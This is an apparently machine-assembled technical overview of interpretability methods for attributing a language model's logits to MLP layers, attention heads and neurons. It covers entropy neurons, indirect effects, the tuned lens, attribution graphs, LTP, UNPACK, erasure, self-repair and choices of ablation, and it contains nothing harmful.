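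The effect can be large on particular texts. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages, which makes GPT-2 Small very confident in the second copy because it can predict the repetition. When they capped neuron 2378's activation at its average from the first copy, the entropy of the predictions in the second copy fell by up to 70%. The neuron thus makes the model less certain, which slightly increases the loss when the prediction is right but prevents a very large loss when the model is confidently wrong.

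They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, so the mechanism isn't specific to GPT-2 or to LayerNorm (LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm). The normalisation-free GPT-2 Medium, where these neurons have no effect, is also more confident than the original. Baroni and colleagues report an average entropy of 2.53, against 2.86, and suspect that other changes from removing the normalisation contributed to the gap.

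Such a neuron has no preferred token, so the sign of its credit depends on which token is ahead. Suppose its write has zero projection onto the target direction, and removing it makes the stream 5% shorter. If "has" leads "have" by 3.1, the removal raises the difference to 3.26, so the neuron's exact direct effect is −0.16. On a prompt where "has" trails by 3.1, the effect is +0.16. Averaging over a balanced set of prompts would give zero, so credit for changing the scale should stay separate from credit for writing along the target direction, as in the two-part split above.

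These results concern individual neurons. The last MLP layer also contains neurons that raise the logits of particular tokens, so its total direct contribution can still be large. Stolfo and colleagues chose that layer because only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after it. When an earlier MLP layer increases the norm of the residual stream, it also changes the normalised input of every later layer, so their outputs may change.

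## MLP layers that act through later layers

An MLP layer can change what later layers write by lengthening the residual stream. A later layer can also read what the earlier layer wrote and use it to produce output that affects the target logit. The earlier layer may then be necessary for the answer even though its direct contribution to that logit is zero.

Suppose the stream has two entries, the target direction is $w=(1,0)$, and there is no normalisation. MLP layer A writes $(0,1)$. Layer B reads the second entry, multiplies it by 3 and writes $(3,0)$, so the logit is 3. Direct attribution assigns 0 to A and 3 to B, but removing A reduces the logit to 0 because B's input is then 0.

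In a real model, an MLP layer can act through later layers in several ways. It may write at a different token position from the one where the answer is predicted, in which case its direct contribution to the target logit is exactly zero. It may write at the right position but in directions that have little effect on the logits when the unembedding is applied. Or its write may change which positions later attention heads attend to, so that they copy different information from elsewhere in the text.

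If B is linear, one can fold its effect into the target direction. Let the matrix $J$ describe what B writes in response to its input. A write $m$ then affects the logit by

$$w\cdot(m+Jm)=(w+J^{\top}w)\cdot m .$$

In the example, $J^{\top}w=(0,3)$, so the effective target direction at A is $(1,3)$, and A's write scores 3 on it. B also scores 3, so the two scores add up to twice the logit. Scores that include indirect effects overlap, so they can't be treated as shares of the logit. Real layers are also nonlinear, so $J$ is an approximation that depends on the prompt.

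### Factual recall

The best-known example is factual recall. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, corrupted the embeddings of a prompt's subject and then restored single internal states to see which ones recovered the answer. According to Chughtai and colleagues' summary of the finding, early MLP layers enrich the subject by looking up many known facts at once and storing them at the subject's last token. In "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", this happens before the model has processed "is in the country of", so these layers cannot select the relevant fact. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, then proposed how later layers could extract only that fact.

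Direct logit attribution at "of" therefore misses the first half of this process and credits the attention head that copies the information across.

Chughtai and colleagues kept the enrichment step but explained extraction differently. In Pythia-2.8b, some heads copy facts about the subject whether or not the prompt asks for them. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, one such head still raises the logit for "basketball". Other heads respond to the relation and raise the logits of many answers of the right kind, such as a range of countries. Patching the strongest of these relation heads did not lower performance on average, which suggests that they hardly depend on the subject. Both groups raise the correct answer's logit, so part of the selection happens only when their contributions are summed.

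To separate the groups, Chughtai and colleagues split each attention head's direct contribution by source position. A head's output is a weighted sum over source positions, so its direct contribution divides exactly into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens. They call a head a subject head if the first part is on average more than ten times the second, and a relation head if the reverse holds. The split shows which position a head read from, but not which MLP layer wrote the information there. In longer texts, even the position can mislead, because the model may have moved information to an intermediate token first.

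In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced contributions to the logit further back through an 18-layer research model, using a method described below. The model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. One path starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of several sports. Another starts at the name, raises the logit of "basketball" and lowers that of "football". Suppressing the units behind either path changed the "basketball" logit substantially but affected the other path less, so the two work largely in parallel. Some of the information about Jordan also reached the logit through attention alone, without passing through another MLP layer. These results fit the additive account better than one in which a single step selects one fact from a store.

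### What the tuned lens adds

The logit lens and direct logit attribution both read intermediate vectors as if the unembedding's directions already meant the same thing at that depth. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tested this by training a small translator for each layer. The translator is a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, and training adjusts them so that decoding

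$$A_\ell x_\ell+b_\ell$$

with the model's own final normalisation and unembedding comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens and with less bias.

The translator only applies a linear map and a constant shift, so it can't do the remaining layers' non-linear computation. Much of the information the logit lens misses must therefore already be in the stream, but in a different basis. For a write at layer $\ell$, the translator implies a corrected target direction, $A_\ell^{\top}w$, which plays the same role as the effective direction in the two-layer example. A layer can score near zero on $w$ but high on $A_\ell^{\top}w$.

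This correction is an average over many texts. If a later layer reads a certain direction only in prompts about geography, the translator can't include that effect for a prompt about the Colosseum and leave it out for a recipe. The translator is also trained to match the model's final prediction, so it may use information that merely correlates with the answer. Belrose and colleagues tested for this with causal experiments and found that the lens relies on features similar to those the model uses.

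*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* tests how much the direct reading distorts a ranking, though for attention heads rather than MLP layers. It scores heads by projecting their writes straight onto the unembedding, and notes that this is more accurate near the output and could favour late layers. In Gemma-3-27B, the top heads stayed in late layers when the score used a tuned lens. Activation patching also placed the ten strongest heads in the upper layers of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, but this top ten shared only two heads with the direct score's top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

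The study still recommends its top heads as a group, because removing them together destroys retrieval. In a control experiment, retrieval stayed close to normal after the removal of other heads that also made large contributions to the correct answer, but mainly from parts of the text that did not contain the relevant fact. So a large direct contribution to the correct token did not mean that a head was necessary for the task.

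### A circuit for in-context learning

Gao and Gao applied both kinds of measurement to the learning of arbitrary labels from a prompt. For example, the labels might be "foo" for pleasant evenings and "bar" for bad meals, and the prompt ends with a new sentence to label. The models are Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, all without instruction tuning. In Qwen3-4B, the process runs as follows:

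1. At each label in the examples, about twenty attention heads in layers 10–23 write the class of the preceding sentence. The stream there already contains the label itself.
2. At the final position, two heads in layers 22 and 23 write a code for the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers match this code against the stored classes and copy the labels that go with them.
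4. Attention heads and MLP layers near the end turn the copied information into logits, while about two dozen "brake" heads write against the label that appeared last.

Whether the readers copy anything also depends on whether any label repeats. Sixteen heads in layers 1–9 detect repeated labels, and other heads collect this information at the final position. If no label repeats, the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and do not favour any label.

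The heads in the first step write at other positions, so they contribute nothing directly to the answer. The two heads in the second step write at the final position, but almost all of their effect is also indirect. Gao and Gao replaced the new sentence with one of the other class, which lowered the preference for the original label by 1.33 nats. Copying only the two heads' outputs from the altered run lowered it by 0.53 nats, or 40% of that change. When they also froze the late MLP layers and the attention queries in layers 24–35 (the part of each head's input that determines what it attends to), the drop shrank to 0.01 nats.

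#### Who wrote the logit

In Qwen3-4B, the correct label leads by 0.68 nats on average, and the direct contributions add up almost exactly to this lead. Attention contributes 0.66 nats in layers 30–35 and 0.14 nats in layers 21–29, and the late MLP layers contribute −0.11 nats.

After a change that makes the other label correct, the preference moves by −1.33 nats. Attention in layers 30–35 contributes −1.12, and attention in layers 21–29, which contain the main readers, contributes −0.36. The late MLP layers contribute +0.25, which opposes the change. Gao and Gao interpret this as a bias towards the label that the prompt has shown most often. From these numbers alone, one would conclude that the last attention layers produce the answer and the late MLP layers work against it.

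#### Where the difference came from

To find the source, Gao and Gao ran a prompt with the classes swapped and copied the outputs of twenty readers from that run into the original run. They repeated this with the inputs of late attention heads (those in the last six layers) held at their original values, and then with the inputs of late MLP layers held fixed too. Each cell gives the change in preference in nats, first with rare words as labels and then with symbols such as "foo" and "bar".

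| What changes | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole prompt | −1.80 / −0.95 | −2.05 / −1.30 | −1.92 / −0.86 |
| Only the outputs of twenty readers | −1.08 / −0.54 | −2.16 / −1.52 | −0.86 / −0.46 |
| The same, with late attention inputs fixed | −0.81 / −0.35 | −1.38 / −1.24 | −1.02 / −0.61 |
| The same, with late attention and MLP inputs fixed | −0.39 / −0.19 | −0.79 / −0.53 | −1.09 / −0.52 |

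In Qwen3-4B, fixing the late attention inputs removes a quarter of the readers' effect for rare words and about a third for symbols. Fixing the MLP inputs as well removes another 39% for rare words and 30% for symbols. The remaining third or so bypasses the last six layers. Gao and Gao put the MLP share at about 40%, which is closer to the result for rare words than for symbols. SmolLM3-3B has a similar relay, although for symbols the late MLP layers carry nearly half of the effect and late attention carries less than a fifth.

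Llama-3.2-3B shows no such relay. Fixing the late inputs slightly increases the readers' effect instead of reducing it. The same task can therefore depend on late MLP layers in one model but not in another, even when both models use the same kinds of reader heads.

The shares depend on which layers are fixed and in what order. Gao and Gao fixed only the last six layers of Qwen3-4B, so any response to the readers in layers up to 29 still counts as part of the "direct" third. They also fixed attention before the MLP layers, and if the two interact, the reverse order would give different percentages.

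The late MLP layers of Qwen3-4B thus oppose the change in the direct accounting but pass on a large part of it in the patching experiment. These findings come from different sets of prompts, but both could hold on the same prompt. A layer's direct contribution reflects its response to everything in its input, including what the late attention heads wrote. The patching experiment holds late attention fixed and measures only the layer's response to the readers. A negative direct contribution therefore does not show that a layer works against the answer in every respect.

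As Gao and Gao note, direct accounting generally credits the last component that wrote to the logit, while patching credits the source. In the two-layer example, direct accounting attributes the whole effect to B, and patching shows that A matters. But patching B would also change the logit by 3, so patching does not identify the source unless one also tests what happens when the later layer stays fixed.

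Large direct contributions also predicted the effect of removal poorly. Gao and Gao predicted that removing the seven heads with the largest direct effects in the last layers would reduce the 0.68-nat lead by 0.3–0.5 nats. The measured reduction was 0.16 nats, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 0.56 to an increase of 0.24. The interval is too wide to rule out the prediction, but later components can also partly compensate for a removal.

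#### How complete the circuit is

In the most complete test, Gao and Gao kept 189 heads and the late MLP layers at the final position of Qwen3-4B and replaced the outputs of all other heads there. The reduced model preferred the correct label more strongly than the intact model did. This result supports the account of how the model reads out the answer, but it provides less evidence about the early and middle MLP layers because the model ran as usual at all other positions.

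The MLP layers outside the late group matter much more when the labels are meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food". Removing these layers caused a drop of 3.8 nats with such labels, compared with 1.1 for symbols. With word labels, about half of the preference follows the meaning of the words rather than the examples, and Gao and Gao found that this part does not run through their circuit. Only a quarter to a third of the repeat signal's effect on the answer passes through the queries of the twenty readers. The rest passes through heads and MLP layers that Gao and Gao did not identify.

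### Following the credit backwards

Separating the routes by patching takes many runs. Several newer methods instead carry the target backwards through the later layers, just as $J^{\top}w$ carried it through layer B. They replace each non-linear step with a linear one that fits the prompt, and they differ most in how they treat attention.

#### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues first replace the MLP layers with a model that is easier to read. Its units, called features, are meant to respond to recognisable concepts, and only a small fraction are active at a time. A feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $a^k$ as the feature activations at layer $k$, the replacement for an MLP layer's write is

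$$\hat m_\ell=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a^k, \qquad a^k=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^k x_k\big).$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training penalises both inaccurate copies of the MLP outputs and large numbers of active features. The trained replacement is called a cross-layer transcoder.

For a given prompt, the analysis then takes these steps:

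1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns and the scale of every normalisation.
2. Hold both fixed, and add back the difference between each MLP output and its copy as a constant error term. The outputs now match the original model exactly.
3. Connect features by linear effects. An edge is the activation of the earlier feature times its effect on the later one, summed over all routes through the stream and the fixed attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.
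4. Remove nodes and edges with little influence on the logit. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the explained behaviour by 20%.

To measure influence over several steps, they take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I .$$

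Because the signs are gone, this number does not show whether a feature promotes or suppresses the answer. Two features that cancel each other out both count as influential.

Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much the original model's predictions changed. Influence, which includes indirect paths, tracked these changes better than the direct edges to the logit did, and the direct edges did better than the activations. The influence of one feature on another also had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first.

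These tests are limited because they also keep attention fixed. With attention fixed, an experiment is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, so only effects that pass through another feature test the graph. Errors grow along these indirect paths. One layer after a disturbance, the replacement and the original model respond in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences compound over later layers. Without the error terms, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model reproduced the model's top prediction on only half of the test prompts.

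Training takes most of the compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Individual graphs take much less compute, since each target node needs one backward pass.

The fixed attention patterns cause the most serious failures. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to it. In a multiple-choice question, the graph also leaves out how the model found the right option. Gao and Gao's code for the class of the new sentence works by changing where the readers attend, so such a graph would leave out most of its effect.

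The cross-layer design is a further drawback when comparing MLP layers. With one transcoder per layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produces a seven-step chain through features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapses this chain into features at layer 1. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it attributes to a single early layer what several MLP layers may have done. Separate transcoders keep the layers distinct, but their paths are longer, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 2.3.

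#### Layer-wise Target Propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP) needs no trained replacement. It starts with the unembedding row of the chosen token and updates it layer by layer from the top of the network:

$$t_{\mathrm{mid}}^{(\ell)}=t^{(\ell+1)}+g_{\mathrm{MLP}}^{(\ell)}\big(t^{(\ell+1)}\big), \qquad t^{(\ell)}=t_{\mathrm{mid}}^{(\ell)}+g_{\mathrm{attn}}^{(\ell)}\big(t_{\mathrm{mid}}^{(\ell)}\big).$$

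The functions $g$ play the role of $J^{\top}$. One forward run stores the activations and normalisation scales, and one backward pass computes the effective target at every layer and position. A component's score is the dot product of the vector it writes with the effective target at that layer and position.

In a gated MLP layer, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second value. LTP can recover the whole activation either by holding the gate fixed and tracing the second value, or by holding the second value fixed and approximating the gate by a straight line through zero. To avoid counting the activation twice, LTP gives each route a weight of one half. For attention, it gives one half to the content that a head copies and a quarter each to the query and the key, which together determine which positions the head attends to. Attribution graphs leave out the query and key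 routes.

The best choice of weights depends on what is being scored. Scores for heads and neurons were most accurate when the routes that control the gates and attention had about 80% of the weight. Scores for input words were best when those routes had 30–50%. The equal split is a compromise between the two and isn't derived from any principle.

The main test of components ranked all the attention heads and MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then either set the top-ranked ones to zero or kept only those. On a set of factual prompts, LTP scored 123.5 overall and the next-best method scored 92.8. Scores above 100 are possible because a partial model can favour the right answer more than the intact one. On the repeated-name task, a simple ranking of attention heads by the size of their activations scored higher than LTP, 92.9 to 86.9. The comparison did not include direct logit attribution,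 so it doesn't show how much LTP gains by following the later layers.

A separate check compared LTP with activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads of the same model, using 200 prompts from the repeated-name task. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80, and their top 20 heads had 14 in common. Among heads with a clear causal effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always agreed. Across all heads, the rank correlation was 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. This is good evidence for LTP on attention heads, but the check did not cover MLP layers.

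LTP's scores do not add up to the logit, so they are not shares of it. On 200 factual prompts, the average gap at the input was 0.73 on a normalised scale, compared with 1.01 for the method that multiplies each input by its gradient. LTP attributes the gap to its approximation of softmax, which drops about 2.3% of the credit per layer, or about 74% over the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The ranking of components can still be correct if all of them lose credit alike.

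The method's clearest advantage is its speed. On long reading-comprehension prompts it took 129 seconds, while activation patching took 5,371. On short factual prompts it took 5 seconds, compared with 15 for activation patching. But storing the activations takes a lot of memory, and the linear approximation may fail where components interact strongly.

#### Key-value attribution

UNPACK, the method of Chen and colleagues, also works backwards from a single run, but it passes on portions of credit instead of a direction. It treats both attention and MLP layers as lookups. An attention head compares a query with keys and retrieves values. In an MLP layer, a neuron's input weights act as the key and its output weights as the value.

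The procedure starts with each component's direct contribution to the centred logit. It divides an MLP layer's credit among its neurons according to their contributions. It then divides each neuron's credit among the earlier components according to how much they added to that neuron's input, and repeats this until all the credit reaches the embeddings. For attention, it sends a third of the credit through the query, a third through the key and a third through the value. It keeps the normalisation scales at their values from the intact run.

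Contributions of opposite sign make this division unstable. If two components add 5 and −4.8 to an input, their total is 0.2, and their shares of the credit would be 25 and −24. Chen and colleagues therefore put a floor under the denominator. For contributions $r_i$, it has the sign of their sum and the size

$$\max\Big(\Big|\sum_i r_i\Big|,\ \beta\sum_i|r_i|\Big), \qquad \beta=0.8 .$$

In the example the floor is $0.8\times 9.8=7.84$, so the shares become 0.64 and −0.61. They are no longer very large, but they add up to less than 0.03, so about 97% of the credit is lost. The floor takes effect whenever the positive or the negative contributions, whichever have the smaller total, make up more than a tenth of the total size, so the loss is not limited to extreme cases. Without any floor, though, the method ranked the correct name above the repeated one on only five of ten test prompts.

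Chen and colleagues tested the one-step scores by ablation in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They subtracted selected components from the inputs of all later MLP layers, or of all later attention layers, and measured how much worse the models predicted ordinary text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the score and the drop in prediction quality was 0.86–0.96 for the MLP inputs and 0.72–0.86 for the attention inputs. Components from early layers had the largest effects through later MLP layers, and direct logit attribution leaves out these indirect effects.

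The full backward procedure has been tested only on the repeated-name task. In GPT-2 Small, it gave the most credit to the correct name on 97 of 100 prompts. Versions that traced attention only through the keys did so on at most 21. The full procedure also recovered three known connections between groups of attention heads, each in over 95% of the cases. These results support its treatment of attention more than its treatment of MLP layers.

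The number of paths the method traces multiplies at every step back, and Chen and colleagues report that MLP layers and early attention heads get large scores because so many paths run through them, not because they matter to the task. One can filter the paths by type of connection, but that requires knowing in advance which type to look for. The method needs no training, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of layers, and models above 10 billion parameters may need further shortcuts.

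These methods save the most computation on single heads and neurons. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has hundreds of thousands of neurons but only 32 MLP layers, so measuring the total effect of every MLP layer by ablation takes 32 extra runs per prompt.

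## Later layers that cancel or replace earlier contributions

Suppose an early MLP layer adds 2 to the target logit. A later layer takes that output as input and contributes −0.7 times as much, or −1.4, so the two together add 0.6. Both layers rank high by the size of their direct contributions. But setting the first layer's output to zero lowers the logit by only 0.6, because the later layer's −1.4 disappears as well.

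Rushing and Nanda use the same ratio to illustrate erasure, in which a later component removes part of what an earlier one wrote. They point out that erasure requires the later component to respond to the earlier one. If a layer before them caused both the 2 and the −1.4, removing the layer that wrote the 2 would lower the logit by the full 2. The direct contributions are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from them which case applies.

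### Two ways to end up with no effect

McGrath and colleagues separate cancelling from replacing with a small model. An input $u$ sets an early component to $x=u$, and a later component adds $f$ to it:

$$y = x + f(x,u).$$

They ask which functions $f$ would leave $y$ unchanged when one sets $x$ to 0. Two simple ones are

$$f=-x \quad\text{(erasure)}, \qquad f=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x=u\\ u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \quad\text{(self-repair)}.$$

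| | Early component, intact | Later component, intact | Output, intact | Later component after $x=0$ | Output after $x=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $u$ | $-u$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | $u$ | 0 | $u$ | $u$ | $u$ |

In both rows, the early component has a direct contribution of $u$ and a total effect of zero. A later component that erases this contribution makes a large negative contribution of its own in the intact run. A replacement contributes nothing until the early component is ablated, so direct logit attribution on the intact run cannot find it.

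The term self-repair has since broadened and now usually covers any change after an ablation that restores part of the lost logit. This includes cases where a later layer simply stops erasing the ablated layer's contribution. In the opening example, the −1.4 disappears, which counts as 1.4 logits of self-repair even though no layer replaced the first layer's contribution.

### Measuring both in a 32-layer model

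McGrath and colleagues looked for these patterns in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. The target was the centred logit of the model's top prediction. They computed the direct contribution of every attention and MLP layer at the final position. They then replaced each layer's output at that position with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn, and averaged the resulting changes in the logit.

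On most prompts and in most layers, ablating a layer lowered the target logit by less than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect it to lower the logit by at least that much, because ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on the ablated one. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers, which have few layers after them. Ablating early layers had a large total effect even though their direct effect was almost zero, as one would expect of layers that act through later ones.

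To find out what happened in the other layers, McGrath and colleagues repeated the direct attribution in each ablated run. If $c_j$ is the direct contribution of layer $j$ in the intact run and $c_j^{(k)}$ its contribution after the ablation of layer $k$, the total compensation is

$$C_k=\sum_{j \text{ after } k}\big(c_j^{(k)}-c_j\big).$$

In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They call this compensation the Hydra effect. Many late MLP layers lowered the logit of the top token in the intact run. They lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted the token was ablated, as erasure predicts.

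Over the full set of prompts, the compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where a straight-line fit between the attention layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. But the compensation restored only part of the lost logit, since the slope of the fit was below 1 at every layer past 13. At middle layers, growth in the other attention layers' effects and the weaker erasure together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers supplied more of the compensation for early ablations, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP layers.

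Both the 92% and the 70% come from ablating whole attention layers, not from the MLP layers that McGrath and colleagues also ablated on the same prompts. The study does establish that MLP layers respond to what is already in the stream. A late MLP layer with a large negative contribution may be reacting to a strong earlier prediction, whatever that prediction is about. Its neurons may then have no clear meaning in terms of the prompt.

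Earlier work on GPT-2 had suggested that models learn backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The study weakens this explanation, because Chinchilla 7B shows the replacements even though it was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself might occasionally break components, which would reward redundancy.

### Cancellation in ordinary runs

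Layers also oppose each other's outputs in an intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes corrections between neighbouring layers that occur several times on nearly every token. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that, in Llama 3.1 70B, much of the first half of the network tends to produce outputs that oppose the existing residual stream.

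*Closed Gates Leak* (2026) examines how the next MLP layer contributes to this cancellation. In five of seven model families, the outputs of adjacent layers have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so they point slightly in opposite directions. In models with gated MLP layers, the next MLP layer cancels 15% to 46% of a newly written direction, on average over directions. This happens because SiLU and GELU, the functions that control the gates, are slightly negative for negative inputs, so a neuron whose gate is closed still writes a little, and these small outputs add up.

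If a layer's direct contribution is 2 and the next MLP layer behaves like this average, the next layer reduces that contribution by 0.3 to 0.92. This range can't be used as a correction factor, because individual directions vary widely and the next layer amplifies a fifth to a third of them. *Closed Gates Leak* concludes that cancellation, which appears as a negative contribution, is weak evidence that a model rejects a particular feature, since the next gated MLP layer opposes most of what the previous layer wrote.

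### A large contribution that ignores the prompt

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, traced one case of erasure from start to finish. The model, GELU-4L, has four layers and a stream of 512 numbers. The case concerns attention heads throughout, but the method works for any write. To follow a write $b$ through the network, they computed its projection ratio with a later state of the stream $a$:

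$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the write is still fully present, and 0 means that the residual stream no longer contains anything along that direction. For head 2 in layer 0, the ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote, stayed there through layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of about 91% of the layer 0 head's output across the data.

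The six heads could write in the opposite direction to the early head without responding to it, so Janiak and colleagues subtracted the early head's output from what the six heads copy and left everything else in place. The ratio after layer 2's attention stayed at 0.91, so most of the removal depended on the six heads reading the early head's output.

The early head's direct contribution to the difference between the model's top two predictions had a correlation of −0.70 with the part of the six heads' contribution that responded to it. On average, the six heads canceled 61% of the early head's apparent contribution. The figure for the whole vector was 91%, but the figure for a single direction can easily be lower.

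Janiak and colleagues' adversarial prompts show how this can mislead. The early head's output happens to align with the unembedding rows of a few tokens, including " bottom". On a sentence about a cupboard that ends with "either on the top or on the", the model prefers " bottom" to " top" by 1.07 logits, and direct logit attribution assigns a substantial share of that difference to the early head. When they instead fed that head 300 samples of unrelated text, its contribution hardly changed. The same replacement strongly affected the other heads with high contributions.

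So the early head adds about the same amount to " bottom" whatever the prompt is about, and later heads remove most of it. Subtracting the head's average output would expose this case because the misleading part is nearly constant, but it would miss erasure of an output that varies with the prompt. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and also using activation patching. They studied a single head in one small model, so their work shows that the problem can occur but gives little evidence of how often it does.

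### Cancellation within a single layer

Opposing terms can also offset each other within a single layer's output, without a later layer being involved. *Sparse Readout Prism* gives an example from Qwen3.5-2B. The prompt is a request for the appropriate next action when a source has not been checked yet, and the target is the logit of "verify" minus that of "assume". The final layer's attention and MLP together contribute only +0.7 directly.

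The method splits the unembedding rows into shared directions that it learns from those rows. Directions related to verification and checking account for +3.5 logits of the final layer's contribution. Directions related to "assume" and similar verbs, along with many smaller terms, cancel most of that. The total is therefore small, as it can be when two neurons make large contributions with opposite signs.

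These amounts are less firmly defined than the neurons' contributions. The +3.5 depends on the learned set of directions, and *Sparse Readout Prism* acknowledges that another set can reproduce the same score with a different division. Ablating the whole layer would not reveal the +3.5 either, because it would remove both sides at once. The example also doesn't separate the MLP layer from the attention layer.

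### What to put in place of a removed output

Ablation looks like the natural check on direct contributions, but its result depends on the replacement. McGrath and colleagues list four options:

- Zero ablation sets the output to a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation uses the output's average over many inputs.
- Noise ablation uses the output that results from adding random noise to the input.
- Resample ablation uses the output on another real input, and one averages the effects over many such inputs.

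Mean and resample ablation can give different results. Suppose a component writes +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest, and a later layer adds the square of what the component wrote. The later layer then adds 1 on every real input. Resample ablation doesn't change this, because it replaces the component's output with either +1 or −1. Mean ablation replaces it with 0, so the later layer adds 0. Part of the measured effect would then come from giving the later layer an input it never normally receives.

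The same problem is worse with zero ablation, because a model trained without dropout was not trained to handle a missing layer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats replacement values, such as zero or the component's average, as doses of different sizes, some of which fall outside the range that the model produces by itself.

McGrath and colleagues consider resample ablation the most principled choice, because each replacement is an output the component produced on another prompt. But the method is noisy, so it needs a reasonably large number of samples. It also combines that output with this prompt's residual stream, and the two may never occur together naturally. A resampled output keeps whatever the component writes on every prompt, so resampling measures only what is specific to this prompt, while zero ablation measures everything the component writes.

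The size of a disturbance can itself cause effects, regardless of its content. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controls for this in a vision model by comparing each ablation with disturbances of the same overall size that are unrelated to what the block computed. One of these keeps the size of every entry and changes only signs. The other blocks' compensation depended on the content of the removed output, not on the size of the change. This is evidence against treating all repair as a reaction to being disturbed, at least in this model.

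### How much later components restore

For a removed head, Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's own direct contribution:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\mathrm{logit}-\Delta c .$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. When a head with a positive contribution has negative self-repair, later components lowered the logit further after the removal, which Rushing and Nanda classify as breakage.

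"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" removed single attention heads, not MLP layers, in several model families and measured the logit of the correct next token on ordinary text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. For many heads in the later layers, subsequent components made up for some of the lost logit, so self-repair isn't limited to factual prompts or to the removal of whole layers. The repair was partial on average but varied widely, and for the same head it restored almost nothing on some tokens and more than the whole loss on others. For some heads with sizeable contributions, there was no clear relation between the head's contribution and the effect of removing it.

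#### Repair by the normalisation scale

Even heads in the last block of Pythia-1B showed repair. The attention and MLP layers in each block of that model read the same stream in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after those heads. Removing a head usually reduces the stream's norm, so the normalisation divides by a smaller scale and enlarges all the other contributions, as in the earlier formula for the exact direct effect.

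Rushing and Nanda ablated one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The scale fell on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct logit, even though that head's contribution was positive.

Averaged over many heads and layers, the scale made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. This number is rough because Rushing and Nanda limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% before averaging, since dividing by a very small contribution gives extremely large percentages. The average would also be the same whether the scale repaired 30% of the effect on every token or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. Rushing and Nanda therefore treat the number as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a measurement of its size.

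#### Neurons that stop erasing

MLP layers also did part of the repair. Rushing and Nanda removed a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens on which that layer restored the most. On many of these tokens, the neuron that restored the most did so by erasing less, since its contribution was negative in the intact run and less negative after the head was removed.

On the same tokens, the layer as a whole almost always contributed positively. A ranking of MLP layers would show that the last layer helped, but not that some of its neurons were cancelling the head.

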